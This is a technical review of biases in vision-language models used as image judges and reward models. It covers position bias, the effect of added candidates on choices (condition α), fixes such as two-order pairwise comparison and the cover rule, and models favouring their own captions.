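Asking in both orders doesn't have to take many requests if the aim is to pick one image. Once an image has beaten all seven others, the remaining comparisons can't change the result and can be skipped. When Chang and colleagues replayed their stored answers with this shortcut, they got the same winners with an average of 24.3 requests per group, fewer than the 28 needed to ask about every pair once. A training reward can't use the shortcut because every rollout needs a score.

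Where a service withholds token probabilities, one can vote instead, or estimate the margin by asking each order several times.

### An audit with three orders

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, October 2026) examines how order affects which image a user would receive. It uses 300 prompts from CulturalFrames, a public dataset of requests tied to the customs of ten countries. Each prompt has three or four images by different generators. Human raters had already scored every image 0, 0.5 or 1 for its fit to the prompt.

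The main judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, received all the images for a prompt in one message and chose one. It then received the same set twice more, with the images rotated to different positions. The judge always gave its most likely answer, so a change in its choice reflects the order rather than random sampling.

The judge chose the first image in 48.8% of the 900 messages, compared with the 27.8% expected by chance, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it chose the first image in all three orders, so the user would have received an image with an average rating of 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83, depending on the order.

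Seo measures a choice by its gain, the chosen image's average rating minus the average for all the candidates. Always choosing the best image would give a gain of 0.199. A single order gave 0.039, and a majority vote over the three orders raised that to 0.065. This is still no better than the 0.069 from CLIP, a much older kind of model that measures how well one image matches a text. Order can't affect CLIP's choice because CLIP scores each image separately.

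The label "A" didn't cause the preference for first place. When Seo replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order, the judge chose the first image in 51.8% of messages and changed its choice on 62.7% of prompts. Asking for just the best image, instead of a full ranking, reduced the first image's share only to 44.8%. With three images, however, the larger Qwen3-VL models that Chang and colleagues tested mostly chose whichever image was numbered 3.

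The audit also shows how a fixed order can produce a false finding about content. In the original order, the judge's choices had slightly higher stereotype ratings than random picks would have had. Seo traces most of this difference to one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose images the judge chose for 41.3% of prompts in that order. Across all three orders, the generator's share was 17.6%. The original order followed the file names, which usually put the same generator first, presumably Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. After combining the judge's choices across the orders by vote, Seo could no longer detect a rise in stereotype ratings.

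#### When agreement is a useful filter

A judge that chooses only by position picks a different image in every rotation, so its choices never agree across all three orders. Seo therefore tried keeping only the prompts on which the judge chose the same image in all three orders, first with the 4B judge and then with Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Judge | First image chosen | Choice changes with order | Gain, all prompts | Prompts kept | Gain, kept prompts | Gain, rejected prompts |
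|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.8% | 59.7% | 0.039 | 40.3% | 0.141 | −0.030 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.3% | 43.0% | 0.097 | 57.0% | 0.118 | 0.068 |

The filter works well for the 4B judge, because its choices on the rejected prompts were worse than random. On the prompts the filter rejected for the 8B judge, that judge still beat random choice by about as much as CLIP did on all prompts. Discarding those choices makes sense only if a better judge, such as a person, is available for those prompts.

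The kept prompts may simply have been easier for the 4B judge. Seo argues that they weren't, because their best and worst images were further apart in rating (0.454 on average, against 0.404), which left more room for error. But a wider spread can also make the best image easier to recognise. The effect of spread was weak in any case, as the 4B judge changed its choice on 62.8% of the prompts with the smallest spread and on 53.6% of those with the largest.

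A judge's choices can be worse when a second judge agrees with them. SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter model, put 93.3% of its choices in the first two positions. The 4B judge's gain was −0.060 on the 59 prompts where SmolVLM2 agreed with it and 0.064 where they disagreed. The two judges could agree merely because both favored early positions. Agreement with CLIP, which has no such preference, was a good sign. The gain was 0.099 where CLIP and the 4B judge agreed and −0.018 where they didn't.

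### Why does the 8B judge look almost unbiased here?

Seo's larger judge is the same Qwen3-VL-8B that strongly favoured the first image in the MJ-Bench pairs and flipped on two thirds of the graphic design pairs. Seo ran it with weights compressed to 8 bits, but compression is an unlikely explanation because the 4B judge, compressed in the same way, still chose the first image in 48.2% of messages.

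The 8B judge is "almost unbiased" only on average. It chose the first image about as often as chance would predict, yet its choice still changed with the order on 43.0% of prompts. This may be partly because leanings in opposite directions on different prompts cancelled out. The judge's choices may also not be quite even across positions. Seo reports a p-value of 0.06 for them, far lower than a gap of half a percentage point in 900 messages would produce. The test presumably covers all the positions, as it does for the 4B judge, so the 8B judge may have chosen some of the later ones too often or too rarely.

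The number of images probably matters too. Chang and colleagues found that this model favoured the first of two images but the last of three. Seo's sets have three or four images labelled with letters, so the bias towards the first position may have remained while the bias towards the number 3 disappeared, or the two may have roughly offset each other. Letters alone can't explain the result, since the design study also used letters and found a strong bias on pairs.

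The candidates may also have been easier to tell apart, because they came from different generators whose average ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, whereas Chang and colleagues' close pairs consisted of the images that people had ranked highest. Showing the 8B judge Seo's images two at a time, with the same wording and labels, would separate the effect of how many images it sees at once from the effect of which images they are. Until someone does this, the result is encouraging for one way of using Qwen3-VL-8B but doesn't show that the model is free of position bias.

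### Can a better request reduce the bias?

Everything so far corrects the answers and leaves the judge's behaviour unchanged. One can also try to change how it reaches a verdict.

One simple change is to allow ties. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text. Four judges compared similar-length summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed 24–53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. Adding an "Equal" option and asking the judge to reflect before deciding cut disagreement between the orders by 44–65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. The researchers counted "Equal" in only one order as a disagreement, so such one-sided ties couldn't explain the improvement.

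This may not carry over to images. In Huang and colleagues' study of edited photographs, Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9% of its verdicts even though the judges could declare a tie.

#### Criteria learned from human preferences

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* builds its list of criteria, or rubric, from pairs that people have already labelled, in four steps:

1. A vision-language model sees a prompt and two images, learns which image people preferred, and writes five candidate rubrics that explain the choice. Each criterion must be one that can be checked on a single image.
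2. A separate request tests whether each rubric leads back to the human choice.
3. If it doesn't, the model revises the rubric up to five times and then discards it. About 87% of rubrics pass without revision, and fewer than 4% end up discarded.
4. A language model merges the surviving rubrics into one structured list, which the judge receives with every comparison.

The judge's weights never change, and as few as 100 labelled pairs are enough to build the list. In a guided version, the model that writes the rubrics also sees examples of human preferences, with the reason for each choice. These examples come from the training portion of the same benchmark later used to test the judge.

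The paper measures accuracy on HPDv3, a large collection of human choices between generated images, first in the original order and then with each pair reversed. The gap between the two accuracies measures position bias only if the preferred image usually comes first in the original order. The large gaps imply that it does, since otherwise a preference for the first image would have lowered both accuracies about equally. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the sketch with q and b to these accuracies.

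| Judge and rubric | Original order | Reversed | Gap (points) | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rubric | 86.0% | 54.4% | 31.6 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, guided rubric | 90.1% | 79.8% | 10.3 | 1.79 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5, none | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, rubric | 90.2% | 62.0% | 28.2 | 1.35 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, guided rubric | 93.4% | 84.1% | 9.3 | 2.16 | 0.49 |
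| Gemini 3.1 Pro, none | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 | 1.44 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rubric | 92.2% | 64.4% | 27.8 | 1.53 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, guided rubric | 95.2% | 86.3% | 8.9 | 2.41 | 0.57 |

The ordinary rubric narrows the gap mainly by making the better image stand out a little more, and it barely reduces the bonus for first place. The guided rubric appears both to make the better image stand out more (q rises by 0.94–1.01 for all three judges) and to reduce the first-place bonus (b falls by 41–51%). These figures are as rough as the earlier ones. The mix of easy and hard pairs distorts them, and the guided rubric may also have changed that mix.

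*Auto-Rubric as Reward* concludes that judges already have the relevant knowledge but lack a stable way to apply it. The results only partly support this, because the ordinary rubric would probably have helped more if the knowledge were already there. The large improvement required examples from the benchmark itself, which may have taught the rubric writer its raters' preferences. Testing the guided rubric on a different preference dataset would help settle this.

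A gap of 8.9 points also means that Gemini 3.1 Pro still picks a different winner in at least 8.9% of pairs when the order is swapped. A rubric therefore doesn't replace asking in both orders, but the two can be combined. A judge with a larger q and a smaller b would give fewer split votes.

### Can training make a judge consistent?

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) counts position bias among the inherent weaknesses of feedback from AI models. Training could address this bias directly by showing the judge each labelled pair in both orders and rewarding it based on the two verdicts together.

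The effect depends on how the judge is rewarded. If it earns a point for each correct verdict, a judge that always picks the first image is right half the time, as is one that guesses at random, so this reward penalises position bias no more than guessing. If the judge earns a point only when both verdicts are correct, always picking the first image earns nothing, while random guessing earns a point on a quarter of the pairs. Under this rule, the judge with the 45, 13 and 42 pairs would earn 0.45 points per pair, and could improve only by getting both verdicts right on more pairs.

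A judge rewarded only for giving the same verdict in both orders could get a perfect score by calling every pair a tie or by always choosing the brighter image. The reward should therefore also depend on whether the verdict matches the human label.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on pairs of images but has it score one image at a time. The judge, called the Thinking Reward Model, writes criteria for the particular case, answers yes or no on each, and then gives a score. During training it scores each image in a pair separately, several times. A score for the preferred image earns a reward if it is above the other image's average by a set margin, and a score for the other image earns one if it is below the preferred image's average by the same margin. Because no message contains two candidates, the judge can't favour an image for its position, but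 it also can't compare the two directly.

### A judge can be consistently wrong

Suppose the prompt is "a tall horse next to a red car". Picture A shows a tall horse and a red car in flat light. Picture B shows the horse at sunset, next to a grey car. The judge is biased towards sunsets, and its log-odds for A are −0.8 when A comes first and −1.4 when A comes second. B wins both votes, passes the filter and has a combined margin of 2.2. The bonus for first place is only 0.3, so this judge would do well on a test of position bias, but it still chooses the wrong picture in both orders, and asking again won't correct that.

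Zarei and colleagues also say that their results measure whether a judge agrees with itself, not whether it agrees with people. In Seo's audit, even when the 4B judge chose the same image in all three orders, that image was rated below its set's average on 16.5% of prompts.

Asking in both orders helps training less than the error counts suggest. The judge above is right in both orders on 45 pairs, wrong in both on 13, and changes its answer on 42. With a random order, it makes 34 errors on average. Filtering removes the 21 that come from the order, but a generator can't learn to exploit those. The 13 that remain may share a visible cause that it can exploit, such as a bias toward sunsets. Finding such errors takes human labels, or test images altered so that the right answer is known in advance.

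## What happens when a judge sees many candidates at once?

When a judge sees several candidates in one message, its choice between two of them can depend on a third, even one it ranks below both. This weakness is in addition to position bias, and asking again with the candidates in another order doesn't remove it.

### Why show all the candidates together?

The main advantage of showing a judge many candidates at once is speed. Chang and colleagues measured that, for a group of eight pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B took 0.22 seconds to answer one listwise message and 4.93 seconds to answer the 56 messages that cover every pair in both orders.

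Seeing all the candidates at once also lets the judge compare them directly. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that reads a question, its image or video, and all the candidate answers, then scores every answer in one pass. With four answers, this was about twice as fast as four separate passes on image questions and up to 3.9 times as fast on videos. Scoring the answers together also raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% for a model built on Molmo2-4B. For one built on Qwen3-VL-4B, the average rose only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and separate scoring was more accurate on three of the six benchmarks.

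This model uses causal attention and computes each answer's score at that answer's last token, so adding an answer at the end can't change the earlier scores, but inserting one at the front can change all the others. A general-purpose judge picks a winner after reading every candidate, so any of them can affect its choice.

Yang and colleagues also had 13 other judges pick the best of four answers, either by seeing all four in one message or by comparing them in six pairs and counting wins. On 240 image questions, GPT-5 did about equally well both ways (87.5% with one message and 87.1% with pairs). Qwen3-VL-32B did better with one message (67.5% against 60.8%), while InternVL3-78B did much worse (52.1% against 65.0%).

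*K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses listwise judging to rank image and video generators. The judge sees a new model's output beside four others that people have already ranked, and ranks all five. The more closely its order for the four matches the human one, the more the result counts towards the new model's rating. The people who ranked the four never saw the fifth output, so this check assumes that adding it shouldn't change the order of the other four.

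### The condition that judges break

Suppose a judge sees two pictures for the prompt "a tall horse next to a red car" and picks A over B. We then add C, a blurred picture of a teapot. The judge may still pick A, or it may oddly pick C. But if it now picks B, its preference between A and B has reversed, although neither picture has changed.

The economist Amartya Sen stated the rule that this breaks, known as condition α: whatever someone chooses from a set, they must also choose from any smaller set that still contains it. If B wins among A, B and C, it must also win between A and B. Put in terms of adding a candidate d to a set S, with w for the winner:

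w(S ∪ {d}) = w(S) or d

People and text models also break this rule. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), removing the correct answer from a list substantially changed how models ordered the remaining options. Removing a wrong answer had a smaller but still noticeable effect.

One objection is that a new candidate can give the judge relevant information. For example, a very good picture might show what the prompt could look like and draw attention to a fault in A. Chang and colleagues accept this, so they add only images that the judge itself considers worse than A and B. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a picture with a six-fingered hand might also prompt the judge to check the hands in the others. But the objection matters less when the judge's ranking is used as a reward, where the problem is that two rollouts can swap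 ranks because of which other rollout happened to be in their group.

Under a stricter rule, Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing A over B must stay the same whatever else is on offer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* by having language models choose among three text answers. When the researchers pooled choices over prompts, adding an answer from a model closely related to one already represented took votes mostly from the related model's answer. This shifted the log-odds by 0.10, or the odds by about a tenth. Within a single prompt, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. This small effect could matter for training because rollouts for one prompt often resemble each other.

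### Fifty worse images against fifty copies

Chang and colleagues took 300 prompts from HPDv2 and, for each, the three images that people had ranked highest (A, B and C). They added a fourth image to each set, which people had ranked either lower for the same prompt or last for a different one.

The judge under test also had to score the added image at least a point below both A and B when rating each image alone. In two-image comparisons, it had to choose A and B over the added image in either order. The researchers rechecked every added image that changed a winner and discarded those that failed the recheck.

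In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B picked A from three candidates. The researchers then added a fourth image, which was made for another prompt and which the same judge had rated 1.1 out of 10. The judge switched to B with near certainty.

For each set they tried up to fifty such images, one at a time and always in the same place, and recorded whether the winner ever changed. Because fifty tries will produce some changes by chance, they ran a control with fifty near-identical copies of one worse image. The copies differed only in file compression, a shift of at most one pixel and a brightness change of at most 1%.

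| Judge | Winner depends on which worse image is added | Winner depends on which copy is added | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

The added image almost never won, so nearly all the changes were between A, B and C. On 100 held-out prompts, the excess for Qwen3-VL-32B was 20.0 points.

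These percentages show how often at least one of fifty images changes the winner. A typical single image changes it much less often. For either Qwen3-VL judge, a single worse image changed the set's usual winner about 7% of the time, compared with 2–3% for a single copy.

Adding a fourth image to a set of three changed the winner among the original three in 19–27% of sets when the fourth was a worse image, and in 15–22% when it was a plain grey square. Fifty ordinary, unscreened pictures from other prompts changed the winner about as often as the fifty screened ones, so an added image's influence doesn't come from its being worse. Screening matters because it ensures that each change violates condition α.

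The effect is largest when the candidates are closely ranked. The excess for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 points to 8.8 when the candidates were the images people had ranked first, fifth and ninth instead of the top three.

### What happens inside a training group?

Rollouts for one prompt are often close in quality, so a listwise reward involves many close decisions. Chang and colleagues tested a version that ranks eight rollouts by the judge's probabilities for their labels and uses the rank as the reward. The top four rollouts then get a positive advantage and the bottom four get a negative one.

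The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B each of 128 groups of eight images, generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in two different orders. The top pick changed in 62.5% of groups. In 89% of groups, at least one image's advantage changed sign, so training would encourage that image in one order and discourage it in the other.

A swap between two similar pictures in fourth and fifth place can produce a change of sign, so the 89% figure makes the disruption sound worse than it was. But the disruption went well beyond the middle of the ranking. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two rankings was only 0.33, so about a third of all pairs of rollouts swapped order. Candidates shown late did best, with the last two positions receiving 55% of the top picks instead of the 25% expected by chance.

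Reordering the candidates can lead a judge to pick an image that people rate differently. In a public collection with nine images per prompt, reordering changed the same judge's pick in 63.9% of groups. In those groups, the human ratings of the two picks differed by an average of 0.48 points on a five-point scale. By comparison, the best image in a group beats a random one by only 0.62 points.

To test the effect of a third image in the same setting, the researchers kept seven rollouts in place and replaced the eighth with other samples for the same prompt, all of which lost to each of the seven. In 43.7% of 119 groups, the judge's pick among the seven depended on which sample was in the eighth position. With near-identical copies, the figure was 26.1%, which is 17.6 points lower. Which sample fills the eighth position is a matter of chance, like the order of the rollouts, so the effect probably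 just makes the reward noisier.

### Why doesn't averaging over orders fix it?

Averaging the judge's probabilities over several orderings of the images reduces the effect of position, but it does not remove the third image's effect on the choice between A and B, because that image is present in every ordering.

Suppose the judge slightly prefers A to B, with log-odds of 0.3 for A. A's position adds 1 to the log-odds in one order and subtracts 1 in the other, and the presence of candidate D subtracts 0.5 in both. The log-odds for A are then 0.8 and −1.2, which average to −0.2, so B wins. Without D, they average to 0.3, and A wins.

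When Chang and colleagues averaged over all four rotations of their four-image messages, the excess fell only from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and rose from 22.4 to 24.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B. It rose for the 32B model because averaging made that judge steadier when the added images were copies but barely helped when they were different.

In the groups of eight, the share of top picks that changed with the order fell from 62.5% to 25.0% after averaging over eight rotations. The share didn't reach zero because eight images have 40,320 possible orders, and rotations keep most neighbouring images side by side. The excess from replacing the eighth rollout fell from 17.6 to 11.8 points.

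Blocking attention between the images didn't help either, and the cause of the effect is still unknown. Rating each image alone and dropping the weak ones before the listwise message takes less compute, and it cut the excess for Qwen3-VL-8B to 3.8 points. But this screening can't remove worse images whose ratings are close to those of the contenders. On 58 sets with such images, the excess was 8.6 points with or without it.

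### Picking a winner from pairs

If the judge never sees more than two images at once, a third can't influence its comparison of A and B. Swap-Pair therefore builds its choice from two-order margins, where a positive margin means that one image beats the other. But pairwise results can form a cycle. A rule is then needed to pick a winner, and an ordinary rule can again let a new image influence the choice.

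Chang and colleagues give an example with four images. Among the first three, A beats B by a margin of 0.5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3. Each has one win, so the sum of each image's margins breaks the tie. B wins with +2.5, ahead of C with 0 and A with −2.5. The fourth image, D, is then added, and it loses to A and B but beats C.

| Image | Beats | Wins without D | Wins with D |
|---|---|---|---|
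| A | B, D | 1 | 2 |
| B | C, D | 1 | 2 |
| C | A | 1 | 1 |
| D | C | – | 1 |

A and B now have two wins each, and A beat B, so a rule that counts wins now picks A instead of B, even though no margin among A, B and C has changed.

The cover rule, which comes from the theory of tournaments and voting, prevents this. One image covers another if it beats that image and also beats everything that image beats. Here B covers D, because B beats D and also beats C, the only image that D beats. The rule works in three steps:

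1. Remove every covered image, and repeat until no remaining image covers another.
2. Count wins among the images that remain, with half a point for a tie.
3. If several share the lead, add up each one's margins against the others in the tie. If that is also equal, take the one listed first.

The first step removes D and nothing else, which leaves the original cycle, and B wins as before.

Such cases are rare. Only 4.3% of 256 groups of eight contained a cycle, and in the other groups one image beat all the rest, so counting wins gave the same answer. In the fifty-image test, the worse images lost every comparison 99.6% of the time. With Swap-Pair, the excess in that test was at most 1.4 points for all five judges, but nearly all of that improvement comes from showing two images at a time. The cover rule adds a guarantee for the remaining cases.

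### What does the theorem guarantee?

The theorem is that adding a covered image never changes the winner if the margins among the existing images stay fixed. The proof uses the fact that removing covered images in any order leaves the same images at the end. One can therefore remove the new image first, which leaves the original set.

The margins stay fixed if the judge processes each two-image message separately. Chang and colleagues found that processing messages in batches changed the winner in 0.5% of sets.

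The other condition is that some image must cover the new one. Losing to the current winner's rivals isn't enough. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A wins. A new image D loses to B and C but beats A. Nothing covers D, because no image beats both D and A. The rule removes C, which leaves a cycle of A, B and D. B may then replace A as the winner because of the margins, which would break condition α. Chang and colleagues argue that no rule can both count D's win over A and ignore it.

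The theorem applies only to choosing a single image. The training reward is each rollout's share of wins against the rest of its group, without the cover step. A rollout that loses every comparison gives each of the others one extra win, so their ranking doesn't change. But a rollout that beats some of them changes their relative rewards, even if another rollout covers it.

### Do other judges behave this way?

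The evidence on images comes from one research group and five open-weight judges, and almost all of it uses the probabilities of the first token in the answer. The result doesn't seem to depend on this method. When Qwen3-VL-32B wrote its replies freely, the most disruptive worse image changed its winner in 31.8% of sets, while the most disruptive copy changed it in 11.0%. Judges that reason at length before answering remain untested.

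The effect also appears when the candidates are text. On VL-RewardBench, Qwen3-VL-8B chose among three answers to a question about an image, one of them a worse answer that the researchers varied. For 45.9% of 486 questions, the winner depended on which worse answer the model saw, compared with 9.7% for near-identical copies.

Chang and colleagues tested one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, which returned only text. They couldn't search for the images that would affect it most without its probabilities, so they used those that had most affected Qwen3-VL-8B, three for each of 120 sets. At least one of the three changed the winner in 15.8% of sets, compared with 12.5% for random worse images and 20.0% for copies. Repeating the same question changed the winner in 18.3% of sets, so a test of this size could have missed a moderate effect.

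## Do judges favour text written by their own model family?

Many judges favour text written by their own model family, although the size of the effect is uncertain. In the largest test on image captions, each of twelve multimodal models rated its own captions more favourably than the twelve judges did on average. Some also favoured models that share their components or training data. Most estimates that use human ratings as a baseline come from text-only judges, and one reanalysis of text-only results found no detectable effect.

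### Better answers or a biased judge?

When a model gives its own answers the highest scores, those scores alone can't show whether it is biased or its answers are the best. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with text-only judges. Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and preferred its own 52.3% of the time. Qwen won 50.0% of the time when Llama judged the same answers, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But it won 54.5% when three other models judged together, so by that standard it slightly underrated itself.

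The error can be much larger. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of text-only models answer 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, and no judge saw answers it had written. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties and split verdicts counted as half a win.

| Family | Wins before its own judge | Wins before the other judges | Own judge: own family minus other families | Own judge minus other judges |
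|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 points | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 points | 7.6 points |

The fourth column compares the scores that one judge gives to different families, and it mostly reflects the strength of their answers (the correlation is 0.95). Qwen looks very biased on this measure and Yi looks impartial, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The last column compares the scores that different judges give to the same answers, and there Qwen and Yi favour their own family's answers by exactly the same amount.

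### Three yardsticks

The last column of the table uses *other judges* as the reference. This needs no human labels, but it assumes that the other judges are right on average. It also has to allow for leniency when judges give scores, because one judge can give every model higher scores than the other judges do. Awuni and colleagues' judges can't differ in leniency because they all award the same number of wins.

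Comparing a judge's scores with human labels avoids the need to trust other models, but the comparison still has to account for the judge's general leniency. A judge that scores its own captions 0.8 points higher than people do isn't favouring itself if it scores every caption 0.8 points higher.

*Regression* estimates these effects together. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, describe the score that judge j gives to an answer roughly as follows:

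score = a_j + β_j × (human rating) + γ_j [if j wrote the answer] + λ [if a related model wrote it] + error

Here a_j is the judge's leniency, β_j is how strongly its scores follow the human ratings, γ_j is its self-preference, and λ is the family preference. Without human ratings, one can give each author its own term for how good its answers look to all the judges. This again assumes that the judges are right on average.

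The slope β_j accounts for how well a judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If a weak model can't tell that its own poor answers are worse than excellent ones, it will pick its own half the time, far more often than they deserve. A measure that ignores the judge's ability to discriminate will count this as self-preference, even though the model isn't favouring its own answers.

If a judge's answers really are better and noisy human ratings capture only part of the difference, the rest is included in γ_j as self-preference. The regression also assumes that judges and people share all other preferences. If a judge favours long answers more than people do but writes short ones itself, its preference for length can hide real self-preference.

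### Philautia-Eval: twelve models rate each other's captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) introduces Philautia-Eval, the largest test of multimodal judges. It compares each judge's scores with those of other judges. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images from nocaps, a public captioning dataset, producing 54,000 captions. The same twelve models then rated every caption individually from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

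Averaging over the images gives a 12 × 12 table for each setting, with a row for each author and a column for each judge. The raw averages aren't comparable. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.819 and Molmo an average of 0.490. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardise the table twice:

1. For each judge, subtract the mean of its twelve averages and divide by their standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency and in how much of the scale the judge uses.
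2. For each author, do the same with the twelve values from the first step. This removes differences in how good the captions are.

A model's *philautia score* is the final value when it judges its own captions. It is positive if the model places them higher than the judges do on average.

#### A small example

Suppose three models rate each other's captions. Each cell shows the raw score, then the value after each step.

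| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by A | 80 → 1.22 → 0.71 | 90 → 1.22 → 0.71 | 50 → 0.46 → −1.41 |
| Captions by B | 60 → −1.22 → −0.57 | 86 → 0.00 → 1.41 | 30 → −1.39 → −0.84 |
| Captions by C | 70 → 0.00 → 0.11 | 82 → −1.22 → −1.28 | 55 → 0.93 → 1.16 |

Judge B's scores average 86, so the 86 it gives its own captions becomes 0 in the first step. The other judges scored B's captions well below their own averages, at −1.22 and −1.39. The three values in B's row have a mean of −0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so B's philautia score is (0 + 0.87)/0.62, or 1.41.

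B has the highest philautia score because both other judges rank its captions last, while B gives them exactly the average of the scores it gives the other two models' captions. B's raw scores alone therefore look impartial.

The example also shows a weakness in the philautia score: a small disagreement between judges can produce the same score as a large one. After the first step, A and B agree about A's captions, so A's positive score comes entirely from the lower value C gives them. If that value were 1.21 instead of 0.46, A's score would still be 0.71, because the second step divides by the amount of disagreement.

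#### Results

All twelve philautia scores were positive, both with and without references. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all twelve would be positive in a given setting about once in 4,000 tries. That figure is rough because the scores aren't independent.

| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
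| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

The twelfth model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 1.26 without references.

The average philautia score for these eleven models is higher with human-written reference captions (1.75) than without them (1.48), although references might be expected to reduce self-preference by holding the judges to a common standard. If references bring the other judges' scores closer together, the same number of extra rating points produces a higher philautia score, so the higher average doesn't show that references make judges favour themselves by more points.

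### How far can we trust these scores?

Philautia scores are relative, and they have a ceiling. If eleven of the twelve judges agree exactly about an author's captions and one rates them higher, that judge's value is √11, or about 3.32. (With the sample formula for the standard deviation, the limit would be 3.18, but the table contains a value of −3.25, so Koyama and colleagues must have used the population formula.)

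InternVL's philautia score is close to this ceiling, where small differences in the score correspond to large differences in behaviour. Converting the scores into distances from the mean of the other eleven judges, in units of those eleven judges' standard deviation, turns GPT-4o's 0.55 into about 0.6, Gemini's 2.64 into 4.6, and InternVL's 3.02 into 7.6. InternVL is therefore much further from the other judges than Gemini is, although their philautia scores are similar. Neither the score nor the distance measures how many rating points InternVL adds to its own captions.

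A single unusual judge can also change another model's score. With references, LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that its value for them was −3.25. This increased the spread in Qwen's row and lowered Qwen's philautia score from 0.934 without LLaVA-1.5 to 0.49 with it. These figures are consistent, because a value of −3.25 leaves the other eleven with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which puts 0.49 about 0.93 standard deviations above their mean.

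This is a reason to be careful with Koyama and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o has relatively low self-preference. GPT-4o's score is low only with references; without them it is 1.08, about the same as Gemma's or LLaVA-NeXT's and higher than Molmo's.

The most important limit is that the method treats the other judges' ratings as correct. If eleven judges underrate plain, accurate captions and the model that wrote them rates them correctly, that model still gets a positive self-preference score. A preference that all twelve judges share doesn't show up in the scores. That all twelve scores are positive is good evidence that models rate their own captions differently than other models do, but only human ratings could show how much of the difference is error.

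Koyama and colleagues give examples in which the model that wrote the caption is plainly wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who isn't in the picture. Most judges scored this caption lower than usual, but Gemini gave it the maximum score of 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave its caption 0.940, which is 0.121 above its average. LLaVA-1.5 gave 0.932 to a caption that called rice crispy balls marshmallows.

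### Do captioning models favour their relatives?

Four of the twelve models are built on a Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Excluding self-ratings, nine of the twelve values for how these models judge one another are positive. Koyama and colleagues found that this group had the second-largest number of positive values among the 495 possible groups of four.

That is suggestive but not strong evidence, because twelve coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. In the scores with references, LLaVA-1.5's very low value for Qwen2.5-VL raises the other judges' values for that model to an average of 0.30, regardless of family. If the count of nine comes from those scores, that outlier could account for up to three of the nine positive values.

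The link is clearer among the LLaVA models. Without references, LLaVA-1.5's values for its successors were 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision, which are high for a model judging others. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the part that passes image information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-1.5 have different language models, so a shared language model can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 favours LLaVA-OneVision.

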